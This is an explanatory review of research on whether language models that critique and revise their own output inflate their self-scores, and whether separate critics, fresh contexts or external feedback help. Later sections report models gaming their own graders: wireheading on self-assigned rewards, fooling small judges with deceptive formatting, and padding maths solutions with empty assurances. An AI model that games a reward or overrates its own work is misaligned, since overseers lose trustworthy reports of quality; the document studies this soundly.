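# Whether a language model that reflects on its own output amplifies its biases, and whether a separate critic reduces this

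## What is being asked, and the parts of a reflecting system

In work on large language models, reflection means having a model criticise model-written text and then revise it in response. Many systems that write code or mathematical proofs work this way. If the critic shares the draft's bias, it may approve the biased text, and the revision may even strengthen the bias. Developers often try to avoid this by having the criticism done in a fresh conversation, by another company's model or by a component trained only to find faults. Whether this helps depends on what "bias" means in a given case and on how the critic differs from the component that writes the draft.

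### Weights, context and turns

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, but the context changes from one use to the next. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model, which means all the input the model has when it produces the next token.

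A conversation is a context divided into turns, some labelled as the user's and some as the model's. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the input for each new turn contains all the previous history plus the new message, and that the model's reply becomes part of the next input. Anthropic's programming interface normally doesn't store the conversation. The calling program sends the full history with every request, so it can include turns labelled as Claude's that Claude didn't write. A model's "own earlier answer" can therefore mean either text that its weights produced or text that the context labels as its own, and an experimenter can vary the two independently.

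Reflection involves three jobs: writing a draft, criticizing it, and revising it. A producer writes the draft and usually revises it after a critic has evaluated it. A critic is a judge when it scores or compares answers, and a reviewer when it looks for errors. The same model can do all three jobs, with a different prompt for each.

### The self-refinement loop

That is how the best-known early design worked. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model, three prompts and no training. Write $M$ for the model, $x$ for the task, $p$ for a prompt and $\|$ for joining texts end to end. The loop runs like this:

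1. The model drafts: $y_0 = M(p_{gen} \| x)$.
2. The model criticises the current draft: $f_t = M(p_{fb} \| x \| y_t)$. Worked examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that names a concrete phrase and a concrete change.
3. If the feedback signals that nothing needs fixing, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments), the current draft becomes the final answer.
4. Otherwise the model revises, with every earlier draft and comment in its context: $y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \| x \| y_0 \| f_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| f_t)$. Then the loop returns to step 2.

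The critic in step 2 receives only the task and the latest draft, while the reviser in step 4 receives the whole history. So even this single-model loop separates the critic from the producer a little.

Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the flat maths result to the critic. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, maths accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

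*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to repeated attempts at a task. An "Actor" makes an attempt, an "Evaluator" scores it, and a "Self-Reflection" model turns the score into a written lesson, which is added to the Actor's context for the next attempt. The weights never change, and the memory usually holds one to three lessons. The method improved results by 20% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. But in that test the Evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. This is external feedback, meaning information that the producer lacked, so the result tells us little about what a model can do by rereading its own work.

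The hope behind these designs is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is plainly true for some problems. Finding truth values that satisfy a long logical formula (the "SAT" problem) can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the formula. With a list of politicians born in New York, one can check each name separately. It is much less obvious that recognising an error is easier in an essay, or in a page of reasoning with one bad step.

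### Early doubts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the answer key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In this setting, which they called intrinsic self-correction, the model works only from the task and its own previous output. On a 200-question sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% without the answer key, but rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the key was used to decide when to stop. Stopping this way prevents the model from revising right answers, which a critic without the key often fails to do.

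Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the successes of the original self-refinement experiments. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The drafting prompt did not clearly require all of them, and the feedback step then requested the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues moved that requirement into the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% after refinement in the original loop. Refining the better draft lowered coverage to 75.1%.

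A survey the following year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), similarly found no reliable evidence that prompting a model for feedback on its own answers improves them on general tasks, after setting aside studies that leaked the right answers or began from weak prompts. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback, or after fine-tuning (further training) on large collections of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. Models can revise well enough when the feedback is good, so the limiting factor is the critic's ability to provide it.

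### What reasoning models changed

Those findings concern models from 2023 and early 2024. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer and often re-check it unprompted. An early example was OpenAI's o1, which Kamoi and colleagues added to their survey as a new development. Reasoning models solve far more problems than their predecessors, but re-checking seems to account for only a small part of the improvement.

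In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer, using 3,427 solutions per model from five maths sets. More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The re-checks used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. In a second experiment, they trained two ordinary models on solutions with either one or six candidate answers. Training on six-answer solutions gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on one-answer solutions, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

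*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results. It compared the first full solution in a chain of reasoning with the later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in 7.1% of the remaining cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 13.0%. The two studies count different things and disagree on whether the net effect is a small gain or a loss, but neither found much correction of wrong answers.

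An explicit second pass gives mixed results too. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, put 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, through one unaided revision. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Some simple bookkeeping helps to explain the spread. Let $A$ be the initial accuracy, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

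$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH.$$

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, initially answered only 17.4% of GSM8K problems correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. A model with the same two rates but a starting accuracy of 90% would lose about 14 points. A more accurate producer therefore needs a more careful critic for revision to break even.

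*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. Pooled over the models tested, unaided self-correction helped on every benchmark. It helped most on the logical formulas described above, where it removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, already strong, improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. The study did not test whether a majority vote over several independent answers would have done better with the same amount of computation. Still, the claim that models cannot self-correct is too broad. Self-correction remains most doubtful where answers are hard to check, which is the case for much of what people mean by bias.

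### Three senses of "bias"

The word covers three different problems, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

A model may favour its own text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, give an example in which GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about diabetic mice, scored the translation, and revised it twice. On their scale, zero is a perfect score and −25 is the worst. Humans scored the three versions −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0, so it gave a perfect score to a translation that had not improved. Xu and colleagues call the gap between a model's score for its output and the output's true quality self-bias, and found that it grows over rounds of refinement. A related bias is self-preference, in which a model acting as judge picks its own answer over a rival's more often than quality justifies.

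A model may also miss the kinds of error it tends to make. In the maths experiments of Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although the model had solved only about 75% of the problems. If both figures describe the same solutions, the critic passed at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The critic may have repeated the producer's mistake (a shared error), or it may have failed to correct in its own output an error that it corrects elsewhere (a blind spot). Neither requires favouritism, and the 94% figure is consistent with both.

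Bias can also be a social or political slant. Suppose a model drafts two job references and calls the man brilliant and the woman helpful. A critic with the same slant may find both letters well written and pass them. Neither letter contains a mistake that a calculator or an answer key would expose. But Huang and colleagues suggest that models are better at judging whether a response is inappropriate than at finding errors in their reasoning, so the poor record in maths doesn't settle what happens with slant.

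### Ways to separate the critic from the producer

There are five common ways to put some distance between the two.

| Separation | Critic's weights | Producer's history in the critic's context | New information about this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New role prompt | Same | Yes | None |
| New conversation | Same | No | None |
| Different model | Different | Usually no | None |
| Trained critic | Changed by training | Usually no | None |
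| External feedback | Any | Either | Yes |

The easiest way to create a separate critic is to give the model a new role prompt. The conversation continues with an instruction to act as, say, a strict reviewer, and all the text that led to the draft stays in the context.

A new conversation (context separation) removes that history. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system, Rethlas, built on this idea. Its generating agent keeps one continuous context, so partial results and dead ends carry over between attempts. Each finished proof goes to a verifying agent with a fresh context, which contains the proof and its references but not how the proof was found. The loop ends only when the verifier reports no critical errors and no gaps. A fresh context cannot remove a misconception in the model's weights.

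Using a different model (model separation) is meant to address that problem. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that turns research mathematics into computer-checkable code. The system adds a second model as judge because a single model may evaluate its own output poorly. The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes.

Developers can also train a critic. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a proof verifier and a proof generator improve each other. The verifier trains on the generator's newer proofs, which contain faults it may miss on a single attempt. Such training needs a reliable way to determine what is correct. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports gains in self-correction from a related method that uses known correct answers to select its training examples.

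External feedback adds information the producer did not have, such as a test result, a reference answer or a human correction. It can be combined with any of the other four.

Systems tend to make these changes together. *QED* (2026), another proof-writing system, separates the prover from the verifier because a shared context led to circular reasoning, uses several models to avoid the blind spots of any one, and checks proofs in two stages. Such systems often also use extra model calls and better-worded prompts, as in the concept-writing task above. If one of them beats a model reviewing itself, the comparison doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

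Controlled experiments have the same problem. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own writing. A program that used no model confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a model from a different family judged the same edit in a new one. Across 85 drafts, the models that had written them rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the models from a different family rejected 20.4%, a difference that chance could explain.

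That is no sign of self-preference, but the comparison changed both the conversation and the model. Authors' rejection rates stayed between 13.7% and 17.5% in all four model families, while outsiders' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. The gap for any one family therefore mostly reflected how strict its outsiders were. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other family judge each draft to even out differences in strictness. Isolating the effect of the conversation would also require having the model that wrote the draft judge it in a new conversation.

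## Ten rounds of self-refinement and the growth of a biased self-score

The standard version of the claim that self-refinement amplifies bias comes from the study by Xu and colleagues, which is also the source of the example about diabetic mice. They had six models refine their own work, for ten rounds in the main tests, and compared the score each model gave its own output with an outside measure of quality. The models' scores rose much faster than the measured quality.

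### The loop and its two measures

The loop follows the original self-refinement design but adds the rule that a rewrite replaces the current draft only if it scores higher. The model scores each draft by listing its errors.

Each call contains only the latest output or feedback, so the critic never has the history of earlier drafts in its context.

Xu and colleagues calculate self-bias as an average over $n$ outputs. With $\hat{\theta}_i$ the model's score for output $i$ and $\theta_i$ its true quality,

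$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}_i]-\theta_i\right).$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over repeated scorings of the same output. A positive result means that the model overrates its work.

The mean gap between self-score and truth can be zero even when the gaps are lopsided, for example when the model slightly overrates many outputs and badly underrates a few. The second measure, distance skewness, detects this asymmetry. It takes the gaps in pairs and compares the total size of their differences with the total size of their sums. If the gaps are symmetric around zero, the two totals are equal and the measure is 0. If the model overrates every output by the same amount, all the differences are zero and the measure is 1.

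There were three tasks:

- **Translation** into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. A minor error costs 1 point and a major one 5, down to a floor of −25, so self-bias can run from −25 to 25.
- **Writing with required concepts**, with 100 lists of about 30 words. A text scores 1 if it contains all of them and 0 otherwise.
- **Mathematics**, with 100 problems from the MATH collection. A solution scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

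Xu and colleagues chose less widely used languages because models already translated Chinese into English almost as well as people, which left little to refine. Having people score every translation would have cost too much, so for most of the translation results, "true quality" means the score from BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human reference. They used 28,125 translations that people had already rated to convert BLEURT's scores to the −25 to 0 scale.

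The translation results cover all six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini Pro, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The results for the other two tasks cover only the first three.

### What rose and what stayed flat

On translation, self-bias grew over the rounds in all six models. To check the metric, one graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before refinement and 50 after the tenth round.

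| Model | Human score, before → after | Model's own score, before → after | Self-bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini Pro | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

By the tenth round, all three models rated their translations as almost perfect, but the student saw no real change in any model's translations. GPT-3.5-Turbo's self-bias grew least, but its first drafts already had a self-score of −2.61, so the score had little room to rise before reaching the maximum of zero. The figure of 9.62 for Gemini's self-bias looks wrong, because its two starting scores imply about 8.4, but the growth is large with either number.

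The evidence that the bias grew is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. The averages come from fifty sentences and one rater, and have no margins of error. A more lenient rater might have made every starting bias lower, but leniency is less likely to explain the growth, because the same person rated both rounds on the same scale. BLEURT scores for the GPT-4 and Gemini translations also showed no improvement over the ten rounds.

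In one example, GPT-4 changed the wording of its translation without correcting the meaning. The reference translation describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first draft had "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which gets the animal and the age wrong and reverses the course of the disease. The first revision replaced "At this point" with "Currently" and "he added" with "he clarified". The second changed these to "Presently" and "he elaborated". This version still reversed the course of the disease, but GPT-4 now found no errors in it.

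These surface changes may improve the text in other ways. UniEval, a trained metric that rates several qualities of a text separately, showed steady gains in fluency and understandability for all three closed models. A reader who doesn't know Yoruba might well prefer the tenth version.

The concept-writing task went differently. GPT-3.5-Turbo's first drafts included every required concept only about 2% of the time, and refinement raised this to about 20% by the fifth round. After that the true score levelled off, and self-bias rose sharply. GPT-4 began at about 40% and overrated itself from the start. A critic can notice ten missing words much more easily than one, so refinement improved the drafts while the faults were obvious, and afterwards mostly inflated the self-score.

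### Does the self-score show favouritism?

A model can have a positive self-bias, as defined here, without favouring its own writing. For example, a judge that overrates every Yoruba translation, whoever wrote it, would have one. To test whether a judge favours its own writing, one has to compare its errors on its own text with its errors on other text.

In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini rewrite 100 Yoruba translations in their own words. The translations came from Madlad400-10b, a dedicated translation model, and GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. After the rewriting, self-bias rose for all three models, mainly because the rewriting had lowered the quality and the models scored it as an improvement. This could mean that the models prefer their own style. It could also mean that they reward smooth English and miss lost meaning, since rewriting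 would produce smoother English whoever did it.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, makes the comparison more directly with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote test sentences in less widely used languages and ranked all three models' translations of them. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first. General leniency can't explain this, because it would favor all three models equally. But the models judged each translation only once, so the follow-up doesn't show whether the bias grows over rounds.

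### How selection inflates a score

Favouritism isn't needed for the growth anyway. Any judge that makes errors will produce it if a system keeps whatever the judge scores highest.

Suppose that the judge's score for draft $i$ is

$$S_i = Q_i + b + E_i.$$

Here $Q_i$ is the true quality of draft $i$, $b$ is a leniency that raises every draft's score equally, and $E_i$ is an error specific to draft $i$. The leniency therefore doesn't affect which draft wins. The winner tends to have a high $Q$ and a high $E$, and whichever of the two varies more contributes more to its score.

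Now let $Q$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$. Write $\kappa_k$ for the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with an average draft, the best-scored of $k$ drafts gains

$$\Delta Q=\frac{\kappa_k\,\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}} \quad\text{in quality and}\quad \Delta E=\frac{\kappa_k\,\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}} \quad\text{in inflation.}$$

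If draft quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, then with 32 drafts $\kappa_{32}$ is about 2.07 and the square root is $\sqrt{0.04 + 1} \approx 1.02$. The highest-scoring draft is better than an average draft by $2.07 \times 0.04 / 1.02 \approx 0.08$, while its score is inflated by $2.07 \times 1 / 1.02 \approx 2.03$. Judged by score alone, the improvement is 2.1, of which 96% is error. A perfect judge choosing from the same drafts would have improved quality by 0.41.

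If we swap the two numbers, so that quality varies by 1 and error by 0.2, the results swap too, and selection works very well. The early and late rounds of the concept-writing task differ in roughly this way.

It also matters whether the judge's errors persist. If they were independent each time, a second scoring of the winner would come out only about 0.08 above average, which would expose the inflation. If the judge consistently overrates, say, elegant phrasing, the second score will be as inflated as the first, and averaging a hundred scores won't help. A different judge with unrelated errors would expose the inflation, but choosing better outputs is harder. Averaging the scores of two equally noisy judges with unrelated errors raises the quality gain in this example from 0.08 to only 0.11.

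The refinement loop applies the same kind of selection one draft at a time. It keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the current draft, so the recorded score can never fall. If the ten revisions were just ten more random drafts, the highest-scoring of the eleven would gain 0.06 in quality and 1.56 in inflation. But the model writes real revisions to remove the faults it has just listed, so its own score should climb faster than this. GPT-4's self-score rose by 6.4 points out of a possible 6.9.

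### How noisy are real judges?

The worked example assumes an error five times as large as the differences in quality, and Landesberg (2026) measured something close to this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, which are the only comparisons that matter when choosing a winner. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that always picking the best answer would have brought, compared with 20% in the worked example.

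The answers came from Llama models, so GPT-5 had no text of its own to favour. Ties caused much of the trouble, because GPT-5 used only about 20 scores and gave two similar answers the same score about two thirds of the time. Asking it directly which of two answers was better raised the share captured from 21.1% to 61.2% on matched pairs. Some of those pairs were very easy, but the difference is still large. The scoring format can therefore account for much of what looks like bad judgement.

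A score can inflate even when no model does the judging. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Each round tested four rewrites on a small set of questions with known answers and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The only source of error was chance in which questions were in the set. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 questions held back from the loop. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

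The effect was clearest where there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang gave the recent model Qwen3.5-4B an instruction that already worked well. With 16 questions, the loop measured gains of 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another. On the held-back questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

Hu and Tang's formula for the overstatement is the one used above, with extra terms for errors that candidates share. A bigger test set reduces the error in their case, but a model judging itself has no equivalent fix as long as the same judge does all the scoring.

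### Choosing among more drafts

Xu and colleagues also tested selection without revision. Three open models each wrote $k$ translations of every Yoruba sentence, scored them, and picked the best. The second column below gives the inflation from the worked example, in that example's units. The others give the measured self-bias.

| Drafts ($k$) | Worked example | LLaMA2-7B | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeekMoE 16B |
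|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.75 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 1.40 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 1.73 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 32 | 2.03 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

Self-bias in all three models ends well above where it began, as the selection account predicts, but the details fit less well. Mixtral's self-bias fell at first, and DeepSeekMoE's rose slowly throughout. LLaMA2-7B's rose steeply up to eight drafts and then barely rose, perhaps because the drafts it scored highest were already close to the maximum score. The self-bias at $k=1$ needs another explanation, since with one draft there is nothing to select.

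### Other tests of the claim

In concurrent work, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) objected that Xu and colleagues had relied on reference-based metrics in every experiment except one, which used a single annotator. In their own experiment, the same model edited and judged 23 college application essays over five rounds. They hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, and three of them rated each version without seeing other versions of the same essay.

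The inflation appeared again on a different task with better human data, and it was weaker in the stronger model, GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge's scores were also too high with GPT-4, but the human scores rose in the later rounds as well.

The cause may be different. Each new essay replaced the old one whatever its score, so there was no selection rule. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score every essay without the editing history, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. A stable weakness in the model's weights should have affected those scores too. The gap was statistically significant only when author and judge had the same number of earlier rounds in their contexts, though with 23 essays per condition, a moderate gap could have gone undetected when the numbers differed.

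A self-score seems able to inflate in at least two ways. The shared history accounted for a large part of the inflation in the essay experiment, but scores also inflated in the translation experiment, where the critic had no such history. Removing the history therefore can't fully prevent inflation.

Newer models provide good evidence on the quality half of the claim. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. An answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every requirement. Over five turns of unaided refinement, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 18.7% to 20.8%. Gains were larger in law, at 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *FinLFQA* (2025) reports that refinement on self-feedback alone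 lowered every tested model's scores on long financial questions.

Lee and colleagues didn't record how the models scored themselves. But the models could end the refinement themselves, and on average they did so around the third or fourth turn, when most of their answers were still failing. This suggests that they overrated their answers, although a model might also stop because it can't find a way to improve an answer it rates as weak.

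No one seems to have directly repeated the ten-round experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, using both human ratings of the output and the model's own scores, so the 2024 numbers shouldn't be applied to current systems. Size helped even within that study, as LLaMA2-70B's self-bias levelled off after the fifth round while the 7B and 13B versions kept getting worse.

### A critic with the reference translation

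Xu and colleagues did get better results when they replaced the model's own feedback with that of InstructScore, a critic trained to find translation errors. InstructScore reported the location, type and severity of each error and left the correction to the model that wrote the translation. With this feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini all improved steadily over five rounds, and the scores were much less biased than with self-feedback. In the mice example, the human score went from −11 to −2 and then −1, and the final version had the right animal, age and course of the disease.

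InstructScore had the human reference translation in its input, so the improvement may have come from access to a correct answer rather than from using a separate critic. The producer could use accurate feedback, as earlier studies of self-correction had also found. The experiment didn't include a separate critic without the reference, so it didn't measure the effect of separation alone. BLEURT also scored the results against the same reference that the critic had used, which weakens the evidence for the gains.

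*RefineBench* separates these two factors more cleanly. Gemini 2.5 Pro critiqued its own answers in both conditions. When Lee and colleagues gave it the full checklist, without saying which items it had missed, its pass rate after five turns was 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

The methods described so far don't change the model's weights, so an inflated score disappears when the conversation ends. But if developers train a model on its own judgements, it can learn the errors in those judgements.

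*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential example from Anthropic, describes a method with two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, then criticises and revises its answer several times, each time using a randomly chosen written principle. Training on the final revisions produces a less harmful model. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the better one according to a principle. These choices are used to train a separate preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

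About ten principles replaced human labels for harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. But the system still had human input. People wrote the principles, human labels determined what counted as helpful, and the crowdworkers' ratings would have revealed a model that scored well only with its own judge.

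*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) let the judge change along with the producer. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. Training then pushed it towards the highest-scored answer and away from the lowest, and the new model judged the next batch. GPT-4 preferred the first version's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.94% of the time, the second version's 15.38% and the third's 20.44%. The model's scores also agreed more closely with human rankings as training went on, but it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

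Two rounds of training on self-judgement brought gains that an outside judge confirmed. A later survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), cites Xu and colleagues for the finding that self-rewarding training amplifies self-bias. That claim goes further than their experiment, which tested the selection step with up to 32 drafts and didn't train any model on the result.

More recent studies have run the training, sometimes with poor results. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered a question and then graded their own answer. In one condition, the grade was the reward. On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while its actual score, based on overlap with a reference summary, was near 0.05. A version rewarded for its actual score reached about 0.20 on that measure. In a third condition,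 the model graded itself but the grade did not affect the reward. Its summarisation grades were still too high by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

This set-up is extreme because training acted directly on the grade, so the model could earn full reward by always writing the top mark. In most systems the model can earn a higher score only through the answer it gives a judge, so the quality of the judge matters. In *RLSR* (2025), models in training soon learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o largely resisted these tricks.

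Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show both the early gains and the later drift in one experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on school maths problems. The reward was based on the probability the same model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with rewards based on the true answers. When they kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right, or repeated the final answer many times.

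Rentschler and Roberts next tried a panel of judges, combining the model's own verdict with those of fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found empty arguments that most of the panel accepted. Putting the true answer in the judge's prompt for some problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the true answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

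## Judges that compare their own answers with a rival's

In self-refinement, a model scores its own draft without comparing it to another answer. Many systems instead show a judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and to create training data, and a system with several drafts can use such a judge to pick one. If the judge wrote one of the two answers, self-preference can influence its verdict. Since 2023, researchers have debated how much of a judge's preference for its own answers is favouritism and what else could cause it.

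### The first reports

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used the social psychology term "self-enhancement bias" for a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers. They had six models answer 80 questions, then compared the models' win rates under three model judges with those under 58 human judges, mostly graduate students. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, Claude-v1's was 25% higher, and GPT-3.5's was no higher. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias existed. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled test, because rewriting one model's answer in another's style tends to change its quality.

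Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a clearer effect in news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7B version of Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

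The order of the summaries also affected the models' choices. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Llama 2's choices therefore depended mostly on position, and self-preference had a smaller effect. The study averaged its results over both orders, as most later studies do.

The study had no human ratings of quality, so its evidence of bias came from how often each model preferred its own summaries. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs, with one summary from each model, and always agreed, the shares of wins they gave themselves would add up to 1. The shares added up to more than 1, so on some pairs each model must have preferred its own summary. The sum can't show which of the two was wrong.

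### Deserved and undeserved preference

A strong model should often choose its own answer, because that answer is often better. Later studies therefore distinguish legitimate self-preference, where the judge picks its own answer and that answer is better, from illegitimate self-preference, where the answer it picks is worse. Telling them apart requires an outside judgment of which answer is better, such as an answer key, human votes or a panel of other models, and each of these has its own weakness.

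*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measures how much more often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its own answer than when they prefer a rival's. The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). They preferred the rival's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them (42.4%). The difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

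This measure can show bias in an unbiased judge because it treats every human vote as correct. Suppose one vote in ten goes to the worse answer. That rate is realistic, because two such voters would agree 82% of the time, and in the data of Zheng and colleagues, people who both picked a winner agreed 81% of the time. GPT-4 won 88% of the pairs in Wataoka's test. With one vote in ten wrong, its answer would actually have been better in about 97% of them, so most of the votes against it would have been mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with nearly all the votes for GPT-4 and only about 22% of the votes against it. It would score 0.78, which is worse than GPT-4's score. For a model that usually loses, the same error rate would push the score below zero, and three of the eight models did score below zero.

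A judge may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because that answer is better, and tasks with known answers help separate the two. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on such tasks. Stronger models showed more self-preference, but much of it was legitimate because they were right more often. Illegitimate self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had itself answered badly.

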